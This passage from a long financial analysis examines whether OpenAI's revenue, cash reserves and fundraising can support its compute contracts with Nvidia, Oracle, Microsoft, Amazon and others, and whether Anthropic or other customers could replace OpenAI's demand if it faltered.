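Critics often compare these deals with the telecom boom of the late 1990s. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, lent new phone companies money to buy its products. It recorded the equipment as sales and the loans as assets, and its earnings looked excellent, as om.co recounts. Then the phone companies ran out of money. By 2001 Lucent had written off billions of dollars in loans, and its shares eventually fell from $84 to less than $1. The bad loans were only part of the cause, since demand for telecom equipment collapsed at the same time.

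Lucent lent money to customers who also needed investors' money to keep buying. When investors stopped funding those customers, Lucent lost both its orders and its loans. The main similarity is that Nvidia and Amazon could lose both OpenAI's orders and the value of their stakes in the company if its investors stopped funding it.

om.co points out that the AI companies mostly hold shares instead of loans. Shares are safer for the customer, because OpenAI owes no repayments and can't default on them. For the supplier they offer a larger gain if OpenAI succeeds, but a worse position if it fails, because lenders get paid before shareholders.

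Nvidia is also much better able to absorb a loss than Lucent was. In the nine months to October 2026, it spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares, but it also spent $61.2 billion buying back its own, and it could stop the buybacks if it needed the cash. Cloud companies report using all their capacity, while telecom companies in Lucent's day had laid far more cable than their traffic required.

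The Ohio guarantee weakens this defense somewhat, because it exposes Nvidia to the kind of credit risk Lucent took. But Nvidia is guaranteeing payments on land, buildings and power connections, which should outlast several generations of chips, while the equipment Lucent financed lost much of its value in the crash. If the tenant defaulted, Nvidia would lose little only if another tenant wanted the site.

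### The defense

Suppliers argue that such deals are normal when a customer needs capital long before it earns revenue. A data center takes years to build, and lenders want a tenant with a long financial record. Kress said in August that AI labs were growing faster than "their balance sheets and credit profiles can support". She acknowledged that some people would call Nvidia's help circular financing, but argued that the labs' customers were real and that other buyers could use the chips if a lab failed.

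Danni Hewson of the investment platform AJ Bell partly agrees. She told Rooprai and Bautzer that investors were right to worry, but that with so few companies in the field, "there was always going to be a degree of circular financing". She judges the investments by whether they eventually earn a decent return.

The best evidence that suppliers aren't simply funding their own sales is that people and businesses pay OpenAI for its products. If OpenAI's revenue grew by only 40% a year from 2025, less than half the rate in its forecast, customers would still pay it about $200 billion from 2026 to 2030. That is well over twice what Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft are investing. Most of Lucent's failed borrowers never had comparable income. But some of OpenAI's customers are start-ups that depend on investors' money, so it would lose some of this revenue in a downturn.

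The defense is harder to apply to Nvidia's newest commitments. Kress expects AI labs that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, or roughly $116 billion even if sales stay at October's rate. Nvidia's guarantees grew from $3.5 billion in January to $118 billion in October, far faster than OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI would not need Nvidia to guarantee its rent if customers' payments were already enough to satisfy lenders.

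## Whether OpenAI's revenue can support the plan

In February, OpenAI forecast revenue of $280 billion in 2030, 21.4 times the $13.1 billion it earned in 2025. To reach that, its revenue would have to grow about 85% a year for five years.

OpenAI's annualized revenue reached almost $50 billion in September 2026, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Revenue would have to multiply by 5.6 from there to reach the target. A full year's revenue is close to the annualized pace in the middle of that year, so OpenAI has about 3.75 years and would need to grow by 58% a year.

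OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The lack of growth in the two months after September raised the required growth rate from 58% to 62%. Reaching the higher target of $350 billion in OpenAI's July presentation would require 72% growth.

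These rates are well below OpenAI's recent growth. The table's revenue forecasts come from Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026), and its 2024 revenue comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 (actual) | $3.7 billion to $13.1 billion | 253% |
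| 2025 to 2026 (forecast) | $13.1 billion to $35 billion | 168% |
| 2026 to 2027 (forecast) | $35 billion to $105 billion | 200% |
| 2027 to 2030 (February target) | $105 billion to $280 billion | 39% |
| 2027 to 2030 (July target) | $105 billion to $350 billion | 49% |

If OpenAI reaches its 2027 revenue target of $105 billion, the rest of the plan looks much easier. OpenAI expects growth to speed up again that year, but it would enter the year with flat revenue. Starting from an annualized $50 billion, it would have to grow by about 12% every month to reach the target, finishing the year at an annualized $190 billion. If it grew by 58% a year instead, 2027 revenue would be about $63 billion. OpenAI could therefore miss its 2027 target by 40% and still be roughly on course for $280 billion in 2030.

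Growth of 12% a month is possible for a while. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue rose 77% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 21% a month, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*. Much of that growth followed a model release in July. The next major model, GPT-6.2, was poorly received, and the Journal's sources partly blame that for the flat autumn. Neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had hoped, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*. Annualized revenue in November was about 20% below OpenAI's internal target, which must have been a little over $60 billion.

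OpenAI replied that it was in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential, and pointed to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses. Advertising revenue had reached an annualized $3 billion, 6% of the total, so doubling it would still leave total revenue short of the target. OpenAI has also cut its prices sharply to win business customers (鲍, 2026, *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*), so it has to sell more to keep revenue level.

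Two months is too short a period to show that revenue has plateaued, particularly given how OpenAI calculates it. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that OpenAI adds its subscription income to a yearly projection of recent usage. A few busy or quiet weeks can therefore move the figure a lot.

### Losses and gross margin

Zitron (2026) made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 public in June 2026, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The Financial Times verified the documents. OpenAI's net loss grew nearly eightfold, from $5.1 billion in 2024 to $38.5 billion in 2025. Most of the increase came from OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, when it recorded a $41.6 billion non-cash charge for changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants.

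The operating loss, which leaves out such items, is a better guide to whether OpenAI can pay its suppliers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.8 billion | $20.9 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $2.37 | $1.60 | $1.35 |

OpenAI's loss is still growing in dollars but shrinking relative to revenue. The company spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, more than half of its total costs. It could reduce its losses by training fewer models, but judging by what happened in the autumn, it would probably soon lose sales if a model were weak.

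Much of OpenAI's research budget goes to suppliers. Zitron reports that its expenses to Microsoft alone were $17.2 billion in 2025, $4.1 billion more than OpenAI's revenue that year. About $10.6 billion of that was for research and development, probably mostly training, and $6 billion went toward serving customers.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for OpenAI is largely the cost of running its models. The accounts imply that it rose from 28% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. But Babu and Rooprai cite a report by The Information that OpenAI's "adjusted" gross margin fell from 40% to 33% over the same period, because the cost of running its models had quadrupled. The two measures must count different costs. The adjusted figure may subtract the cost of running ChatGPT for people who don't pay, which OpenAI may record as marketing in its accounts.

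A 43% margin on $280 billion of revenue in 2030 would leave about $120 billion for training, staff and everything else, while a 33% margin would leave $92 billion.

Anthropic had an operating loss of only $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). An AI developer of this size can therefore avoid heavy losses. The comparison with OpenAI somewhat overstates Anthropic's advantage, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners more generously and many of its large computing contracts have barely started.

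### Why OpenAI is using more cash than it planned

OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025, meaning it spent that much more cash than its business brought in. This was well under half its operating loss. Cash burn can be much smaller than an operating loss because some costs, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash.

In February 2026, OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in cash that year. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so to reach the 2026 forecast it would have to burn an average of about $14 billion in each of the other three quarters.

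OpenAI expects to burn more cash in 2026 mainly because of computing contracts and hardware development, including its Jalapeno chip, and not because of weak sales. 杨 reports that the 2026 revenue forecast is $35 billion, about 16% above an earlier one, which must have been around $30 billion. If that was also the February forecast, OpenAI had planned to spend $55 billion ($30 billion of revenue plus $25 billion of burn) and now plans to spend $80 billion. Suppliers are receiving more from OpenAI in 2026 than they could have expected in February, but the company is using up its cash faster.

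### The gap between compute spending and revenue

鲍 reports that OpenAI's July presentation forecast total revenue of about $840 billion from 2026 to 2030. That would not cover the $856 billion bill for compute and infrastructure, even before salaries.

The presentation also put cash burn for the five years at $278 billion. Revenue plus burn gives total spending of $1,118 billion, 77% of it for compute and infrastructure. The table uses the December forecasts for 2026 and 2027, assigns the rest of the July totals to 2028 through 2030, and applies the 77% share to every period.

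| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 to 2030 | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $35 billion | $105 billion | $700 billion | $840 billion |
| Other costs | $19 billion | $34 billion | $209 billion | $262 billion |
| Revenue left for compute | $16 billion | $71 billion | $491 billion | $578 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $61 billion | $111 billion | $684 billion | $856 billion |
| Gap | $45 billion | $40 billion | $193 billion | $278 billion |

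Revenue would cover about a quarter of the compute bill in 2026, nearly two-thirds in 2027 and more than 70% after that. The gap in the final three years averages $64 billion a year. That figure is probably too low, because the July totals may not include all of the extra spending since added to the 2026 forecast.

The forecasts had been improving until then. Stan notes that in May OpenAI expected to burn about $305 billion over the five years, and that by July the forecast was $27 billion lower, even though compute spending had gone up since February. Stan explains this by saying that partners finance much of the construction, which keeps it out of OpenAI's cash flow. If some of the $856 billion is partners' money, OpenAI's own bill is smaller than the table shows and its other costs are larger, but the gap stays the same.

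OpenAI held more than $130 billion of cash at the end of September, according to 박. If it burns $14 billion in the fourth quarter and $40 billion in 2027, it will have about $76 billion left at the end of 2027. If it then burns $64 billion a year, it would run out of cash in early 2029 and need about $117 billion more to reach the end of 2030.

Other estimates are of a similar size. The Financial Times reported in September that OpenAI could use up the $122 billion it raised in March as early as 2028. In November 2025, HSBC's analysts estimated a funding shortfall of $207 billion through 2030. Subtracting the March round leaves $85 billion, assuming HSBC hadn't already counted any of that money, but OpenAI has raised its spending plans since that estimate.

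All of this assumes that OpenAI meets its revenue forecasts. The next table shows how lower 2027 revenue would affect its cash. It assumes that OpenAI's costs fall by 40 cents for each dollar of lost revenue, 20 cents because Microsoft gets 20% of sales and 20 cents because OpenAI runs its models less, and that the rest of its spending doesn't change.

| 2027 revenue | Cash burn in 2027 | Cash left at the end of 2027 |
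|---|---|---|
| $105 billion (OpenAI's forecast) | $40 billion | $76 billion |
| $63 billion (58% annual growth) | $65 billion | $51 billion |
| $50 billion (no growth) | $73 billion | $43 billion |

Even without revenue growth, OpenAI could pay its suppliers through 2027 from money it already has. Paying them in 2028 would be much harder because the payments under its largest contracts will be rising. The July forecasts imply about $350 billion of revenue for 2028 and 2029 together, or an average of $175 billion a year. If revenue were still $50 billion or $60 billion, OpenAI would need to renegotiate those contracts or raise more than $100 billion in a single year. BNP Paribas's reassurance about near-term payments therefore still holds, but it covers little more than a year.

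### Raising the rest of the money

Raising $117 billion would be manageable at a valuation near $1.25 trillion, because OpenAI would have to sell new investors about 9% of the company. At half that valuation, it would have to sell about 16%. But a slowdown would both increase the amount OpenAI needs and lower its share price.

Investors have already become harder to persuade. *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI has cut its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, lowered the valuation it is asking for, and given investors more time to decide. The full $20 billion would cover about four months of the average gap after 2027.

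A stock market listing could bring in much more. OpenAI filed for one confidentially in June, planning to list in the autumn, but then postponed it. The official reason was public concern about the risks of AI, but some investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI also doubted whether the market would reasonably value a company with such losses. On September 15, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, and OpenAI now aims for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

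Anthropic's listing in November raised at least $81 billion, so public investors can supply money on the scale OpenAI needs. But they may not value OpenAI as highly as Anthropic. One investor in both companies told the Financial Times, "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another." Dina reports that two investors said OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improved quickly.

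OpenAI's remaining option is to borrow, which it plans to do. But it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes its debt expensive.

### The missed targets in spring 2026

OpenAI missed internal targets for users and revenue before shares in Oracle, CoreWeave and chip companies fell in April.

The missed target was a poor guide to the rest of the year. Revenue grew by about 50% from the second quarter to the third, and the forecast for 2026 ended up higher than before. Investors who sold because they expected weak revenue in 2026 were wrong, but those who doubted that OpenAI could afford its contracts had a better case, since its cash burn turned out far higher than planned.

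A missed internal target is also hard for outsiders to interpret. Companies often set ambitious targets to motivate staff, so a 20% miss can mean that business is poor or that the target was unrealistic. It matters more to suppliers whether OpenAI based its computing contracts on the target, because it would then have reserved capacity for customers it doesn't have.

### October 8 and the missing $18 billion

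On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion. Other outlets put it at $68 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told prospective investors the figure was approaching $50 billion. Technology shares had opened lower that day and fell faster after the report.

Most of the difference came from how OpenAI counted sales made through partners. When a customer buys an AI service through a cloud provider, the provider keeps part of the payment, say $30 of $100. The AI company gets the other $70. It records $100 of sales and $30 of expenses if it reports gross revenue, or $70 of sales if it reports net revenue.

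Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that Anthropic uses the gross method for certain partner sales, while OpenAI uses the net method. Accounting rules allow both, depending on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. The higher OpenAI figure came from recalculating its revenue using Anthropic's method, because investors had wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

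OpenAI therefore did not lose $18 billion of business. The lower figure also fits its quarterly revenue. If annualized revenue grew 77% to about $50 billion during the third quarter, it started near $28 billion and averaged about $38 billion, or $9.5 billion for the quarter. OpenAI reported $10 billion.

The correction still gave suppliers' shareholders a reason to worry. The partners' $18 billion never reaches OpenAI, so OpenAI can't spend it on compute. Anyone who used the $68 billion figure to judge OpenAI's ability to pay had overestimated its income by 36%. To reach $280 billion in 2030, revenue would have to grow 58% a year from $50 billion, compared with 46% a year from $68 billion.

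### What one-day share moves can show

Shares fell again on December 4, after the Journal reported that OpenAI's growth had stalled. The table compares the two days. The figures come from Wheatley and Deutscher, with two exceptions. The Nebius figure for October 8 is from Moadel's *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off* (2026), and the Nasdaq figure for December 4 is from Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026).

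| Shares | October 8 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −8% | −12% |
| Nebius | −6% (early afternoon) | −11% |
| Oracle | −5.5% | — |
| Intel | −5.3% | −7% |
| AMD | −4% | −8% |
| Broadcom | −4% | Almost −8% |
| Nvidia | −2.9% | Almost −8% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.25% | −2.4% (afternoon) |

The suppliers fell more than the index on both days, so investors thought the news was worse for these companies than for other technology companies. On October 8, CoreWeave and Oracle fell further than Nvidia, which is roughly what one would expect from their finances.

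But Intel fell almost as much as Oracle, and it has no publicly known OpenAI contract of comparable size. Risky shares also tend to move more than the market. If CoreWeave's shares usually move twice as much as the Nasdaq, the market's decline would account for 2.5 percentage points of their fall on October 8, leaving 5.5 points to explain.

Comparing CoreWeave with Nebius helps isolate the effect of CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI, because Nebius is also a specialist AI cloud but is not among OpenAI's large suppliers. In the early afternoon of October 8, CoreWeave was down 7% and Nebius 6%. Their falls on December 4 also differed by one percentage point. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI therefore explain little of its fall on either day. Investors may instead have reasoned that if OpenAI bought less compute, rental prices would drop for every provider, including those that have never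 dealt with OpenAI.

Moadel instead attributed the October 8 falls in CoreWeave, Nebius and Oracle to borrowing costs, because all three had borrowed heavily and a fund of cloud companies was down only 0.9%. That fits the view that debt is the main danger. But the effect of borrowing costs is hard to separate from that of the news about OpenAI, because lenders would also charge these companies more if they trusted the companies' customers less.

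The share price falls on December 4 are even harder to interpret. Nvidia's was nearly three times as large as in October, but its shares were also reacting to a report that it would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly filing, two weeks after news that regulators were examining its accounting. The size of the fall therefore doesn't measure Nvidia's dependence on OpenAI. AMD and Broadcom had no late filing, and their shares fell about as much as Nvidia's, either because of OpenAI or because investors were selling chip shares in general.

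Even a perfect measure of how a supplier's share price reacts to bad news about OpenAI would not show how much the supplier depends on OpenAI. The fall in the price reflects the increase in the probability of a loss, multiplied by the size of that loss. If CoreWeave loses 8% of its value because of OpenAI, investors might think that an OpenAI failure has become 10 percentage points more likely and would destroy 80% of CoreWeave's value, or that it has become 20 points more likely and would destroy 40%. CoreWeave would be twice as dependent on OpenAI in the first case, but its shares would fall by the same amount in both.

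## Whether other customers could replace OpenAI

If OpenAI bought less, a supplier's losses would depend on whether OpenAI could legally stop paying and who else would rent the capacity. Most of OpenAI's contract terms are secret. Suppliers could probably find other customers easily for small amounts of capacity in 2026, but there is much less evidence that they could do so for the several gigawatts OpenAI plans to rent later in the decade.

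### What OpenAI could legally stop buying

OpenAI has signed $730.4 billion of contracts, including $688 billion with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. No public document gives the cancellation terms, minimum payments or delivery deadlines for these three companies. AIStockWire warns that the lack of public cancellation terms doesn't mean OpenAI can cancel these contracts. OpenAI can partly cancel the other $42.4 billion, which is with CoreWeave and Cerebras.

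Much more is known about Anthropic's contracts than OpenAI's, because a company that sells shares to the American public has to describe its main commitments. Anthropic described its commitments in filings before its November listing, including its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If OpenAI goes ahead with its postponed listing in 2027, investors will probably learn the terms of its contracts then.

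| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contracts | $730.4 billion | $671.5 billion |
| Non-cancelable | None disclosed | $441.7 billion (66%) |
| Partly cancelable | $42.4 billion (6%) | $218 billion (32%) |
| Remainder | $688 billion (94%) | About $12 billion (2%) |

AIStockWire notes that Anthropic can still end its non-cancelable deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Anthropic can also drop some parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft fails to deliver them. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Amazon may have similar terms, but OpenAI negotiated its $250 billion commitment to Microsoft differently, as part of a corporate restructuring.

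Cancellation terms can make a contract worth far less than its headline value. Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total. But either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's share-offering document (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceX can therefore count on only about $3.75 billion at any time, or 8% of the headline value.

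Even a non-cancelable contract gives limited protection if the customer runs out of money. In an American bankruptcy, a company can reject contracts it hasn't finished carrying out, and the supplier then has to claim damages alongside other creditors. A supplier would usually rather accept lower rent to avoid that. The legal terms therefore matter most if OpenAI can afford the capacity but no longer wants it.

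### OpenAI contracts that changed in 2026

Most reported changes to OpenAI's computing contracts in 2026 were increases, such as the one to its Amazon contract, and OpenAI was still signing new contracts in November.

When OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their partnership in April, OpenAI gave up its share of the revenue from OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts and sells. That share had historically been 20%, according to Epoch AI. The companies probably did not make a large cut to OpenAI's $250 billion Azure commitment at the same time. Microsoft's commercial backlog grew by $51 billion that quarter, so offsetting such a cut would have required even more new business from other customers.

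Nvidia scaled back its planned investment in OpenAI. It also scaled back the proposed Ohio guarantee, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026). Both changes made it harder for OpenAI to finance its computing capacity, but neither canceled an order.

Construction delays have been a more common problem. On Oracle's September earnings call, analysts asked about possible delays at the Stargate sites that OpenAI and Oracle have announced in New Mexico and Wisconsin. Clay Magouyrk, Oracle's co-chief executive, replied that neither site would affect the company's forecasts for fiscal 2027, according to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report that includes a transcript. Oracle was still applying for an air permit in New Mexico and arranging grid power in Wisconsin.

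Magouyrk also said Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings in Abilene, Texas, with 75% of the site's capacity. Zitron's sources said four or fewer buildings were working that month. The counts may differ because a building can be handed over before all its chips are running.

OpenAI may also slow its own plans. In early November it was discussing whether to revise its expected capacity for 2027, after candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won American elections, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). If such restrictions prevent a site from getting a permit, the supplier will have no capacity there to rent to another customer.

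### What Oracle's renewals show

Oracle argues that it could quickly rent OpenAI's capacity to someone else. It builds its AI systems to a uniform design, has more than 700 AI customers and moves thousands of chips between them every day. Magouyrk has said a transfer takes hours, according to *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*.

The results Oracle reported in September 2026 support the argument under current market conditions. Customers were using 97.9% of its AI chips. Oracle renewed or resold all the chip contracts that expired in the quarter at prices 20% above the original ones, and most of those chips were at least four years old. Chips normally lose value as they age, because newer ones do more work with the same electricity. Customers who pay more for a four-year-old chip than it cost to rent when new must be unable to get enough newer ones.

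But the expiring contracts were probably small, though Oracle gave no number for them. Most covered chips installed in 2022 or earlier, when Oracle's AI business was a fraction of its current size. In the same quarter, Oracle delivered 850 megawatts of new AI capacity, nearly three times as much as in the quarter before. Its original contract with OpenAI is for 4.5 gigawatts, which would take more than five quarters to deliver at that record rate. Finding customers for that much capacity at once would be much harder than finding them for a few thousand old chips.

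Moving capacity within hours also helps only if another customer is waiting for it. The article on Oracle's oversupply risk calls this a "fatal flaw" and cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that data center occupancy would peak in late 2026 and then decline as new sites opened. Oracle's occupancy was still very high in September, so the forecast had not yet proved right or wrong.

Microsoft, one of Oracle's largest customers, declined to renew a contract for AI capacity and has been switching it off in recent months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Bloomberg's sources said the equipment used older Nvidia chips and no longer met Microsoft's specifications. The capacity had supported conversational search on Bing, and Oracle did not disclose its size or price, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg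 Reports Microsoft Is Winding Down Oracle AI Cloud Use* (2026).

Microsoft's departure is consistent with Oracle's renewal figures, which include chips resold to a new customer. Oracle may have rented Microsoft's capacity to another customer at a higher price. But Microsoft's departure shows that a large customer can reject old chips even during a shortage, so OpenAI's replacements may have to be smaller or less demanding companies.

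Microsoft has also turned down an option to more than double the capacity it rents from Nscale in Texas, which could have brought Nscale tens of billions of dollars, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026). Bloomberg describes a wider reassessment of Microsoft's cloud partnerships. Few companies are big enough to take over a large part of an OpenAI contract, and suppliers have one fewer candidate if Microsoft wants to rent less from others.

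### What a supplier would lose on one gigawatt

Suppose OpenAI leaves a one-gigawatt contract with three years left, priced at the Oracle contract's average of $13.3 billion a year. The supplier had expected $39.9 billion over those three years. In a shortage, it finds new customers after three months, but they pay 10% less because they know the supplier is in a hurry. In a glut, the site stands empty for a year and the new customers pay 40% less.

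| | Shortage | Glut |
|---|---|---|
| Time without a customer | 3 months | 12 months |
| New rent per year | $12.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| Revenue over the three years | $32.9 billion | $16.0 billion |
| Lost revenue | $7.0 billion (17.5%) | $23.9 billion (60%) |

The shortage column may be too pessimistic for a single gigawatt in 2026, because a supplier that lost OpenAI might be able to resell the capacity at a higher price. If it got 20% more than the old price, as Oracle did on its renewals, it would collect $43.9 billion and end up $4.0 billion better off without OpenAI. A 9% increase would make up for the three empty months. According to Cape Fear Advisors, recent three-year contracts at the cloud company IREN pay more than $20 million a year per megawatt, about 50% above Oracle's price.

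In the glut, the new rent is $8.0 million a year per megawatt. That is below the lowest five-year contract on Cape Fear Advisors' list, at $9.7 million, and below the $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year needed to recover construction costs within five years. Rents could fall further, because owners with empty sites would undercut one another. Once a data center exists, its owner gains from any rent above the cost of running it, which was $2 million a year per megawatt in the earlier example of two suppliers.

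The indebted supplier in that example needs $11 billion a year for running costs and loan payments. In the shortage, it would be about $2 billion short in the first year and then have roughly $1 billion left over each year. In the glut, it would be $11 billion short in the first year and $3 billion short in each of the next two. Moerdler's warning about companies that mainly rent out compute applies to the glut.

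OpenAI is also more likely to give up a large amount of capacity during a glut. It has little reason to do so while demand is strong, because it could use the chips or, if its contracts allow, rent them to others. If it left because it had run out of money, demand for AI would quite possibly be weak already, and its departure would add to the surplus. If its capacity grows by 74% a year, OpenAI will be using about 10 gigawatts at the end of 2028. If it left then, suppliers would have to look for tenants for all of that capacity at once.

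### Anthropic as the main alternative

Anthropic is the most obvious replacement, and in 2026 it clearly wanted more capacity. In the third quarter it incurred $5.0 billion in costs for compute rented under short-term commitments, which it says is significantly more expensive than compute under its multi-year contracts. These costs helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

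At the short-term price of about $40 billion a year per gigawatt, $5.0 billion a quarter pays for half a gigawatt. Anthropic would pay only about $1.7 billion a quarter for the same amount of OpenAI's capacity at Oracle's price, so it would have a strong reason to take it over. But half a gigawatt is only a ninth of OpenAI's original contract with Oracle. Anthropic's unmet demand could be larger, since it may want more capacity than it can currently find.

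Anthropic's longer-term growth could absorb far more. Peterson (2026) estimates from Anthropic's announced deals that its capacity will grow from 2 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade, about the same as OpenAI's plan. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026) cites a more cautious count by The Information, which found that Anthropic signed deals for at least 14.8 gigawatts between October 2025 and early September 2026, on top of the 1 to 2 gigawatts it already had.

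However, Anthropic has already contracted with other suppliers for much of this growth. It would need OpenAI's capacity only if it grew faster than planned or its own suppliers delivered late. It also can't easily drop its existing contracts and take OpenAI's capacity instead, because about two-thirds of their value is non-cancelable.

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments differ because they count different things:

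- At least $475 billion covers future cloud purchases only, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.
- AIStockWire's $671.5 billion counts signed computing contracts at face value, including maximum amounts, but leaves out data center leases.
- About $900.9 billion, from Anthropic's filing of November 10, includes an estimated $451.2 billion for leases that had not started by the end of September. Anthropic can terminate some of those leases, and others depend on conditions such as the landlord getting permits.

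### How much of the market the two companies represent

AIStockWire attributes about 89% of $1.57 trillion in signed contracts to OpenAI and Anthropic. Their two totals add up to $1,401.9 billion, which matches that share. Its OpenAI entries match the announced deals.

Anthropic's entries are harder to check. The filing lists Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud as $121.3 billion. AIStockWire counts $248 billion in commitments to Amazon from OpenAI and Anthropic together. Subtracting OpenAI's $138 billion leaves about $110 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic has also committed up to $45 billion to SpaceX, up to $44.6 billion to Nscale (according to Cape Fear Advisors) and at least $30 billion to Microsoft. These five commitments come to about $351 billion, slightly more than half of Anthropic's total. Much of the rest is probably recent, because AIStockWire traced $245 billion in commitments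 that Anthropic had signed or amended since June.

The 89% is a share of large contracts for outside capacity, so it overstates the two companies' share of demand for AI chips. It excludes the capacity that Google and Meta build for themselves, which is much of what they use. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, although their share may become much larger within a few years. A May report by The Information, relayed in Telecomlive's *Two of the biggest cash-burning AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI*, attributed roughly half of the cloud companies' $2 trillion backlog to OpenAI and Anthropic.

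Suppliers have many other customers, but few sign contracts as large as OpenAI's. The next two on AIStockWire's list are Microsoft, with $70.9 billion, and Meta, with $65.2 billion. Together they have signed for less than half the value of OpenAI's contract with Oracle.

The table shows which suppliers OpenAI and Anthropic share. A dash means AIStockWire counts no contract. The information on Anthropic's AMD deal comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

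| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | — |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | At least $30 billion |
| Amazon | $138 billion | About $110 billion |
| Google | — | $121.3 billion |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts | Up to 2 gigawatts |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | At least 1 gigawatt |

Amazon could probably transfer capacity from OpenAI to Anthropic most easily, because it already serves both on a large scale. Amazon's total revenue might then hardly change, but it would depend much more on Anthropic. Oracle would need a replacement most urgently. It has no Anthropic contract on the list, so there is room for a new one, and Anthropic could presumably use Oracle's Nvidia chips because it already rents Nvidia chips from Microsoft. But Oracle would be in a weak negotiating position, because Anthropic would know how badly Oracle needed a customer.

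### Whether two large customers are safer than one

Having Anthropic as a second large customer protects suppliers well if OpenAI loses business to it, because Anthropic would need more chips to handle the added work. OpenAI's flat revenue after the release of GPT-6.2 may be due to this kind of loss.

Anthropic offers suppliers much less protection if overall demand for AI falls. Suppose each company has a 10% chance of getting into trouble. If the causes are unrelated, Anthropic will be in trouble in only 10% of the cases where a supplier has to replace OpenAI. If half of each company's risk comes from a fall in demand that would hit both, that share rises to slightly more than half.

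Anthropic's finances are exposed to such a fall because many of its customers can use less or leave with little or no notice. In the first half of 2026, about 80% of its revenue came from businesses that pay according to use. Kahn reports that in June its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future revenue. That is about 2% of the $475 billion Anthropic has promised to cloud companies. Anthropic has been offering discounts for multi-year contracts with minimum payments, which would narrow the gap.

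Like OpenAI, Anthropic gets money from its suppliers. Broadcom's $42 billion of notes pay for Anthropic's chip rent, and the 9% interest accumulates instead of being due in cash. Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), so Anthropic could lose some of that money if its sales fell. AMD has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft has agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to Fierce Network.

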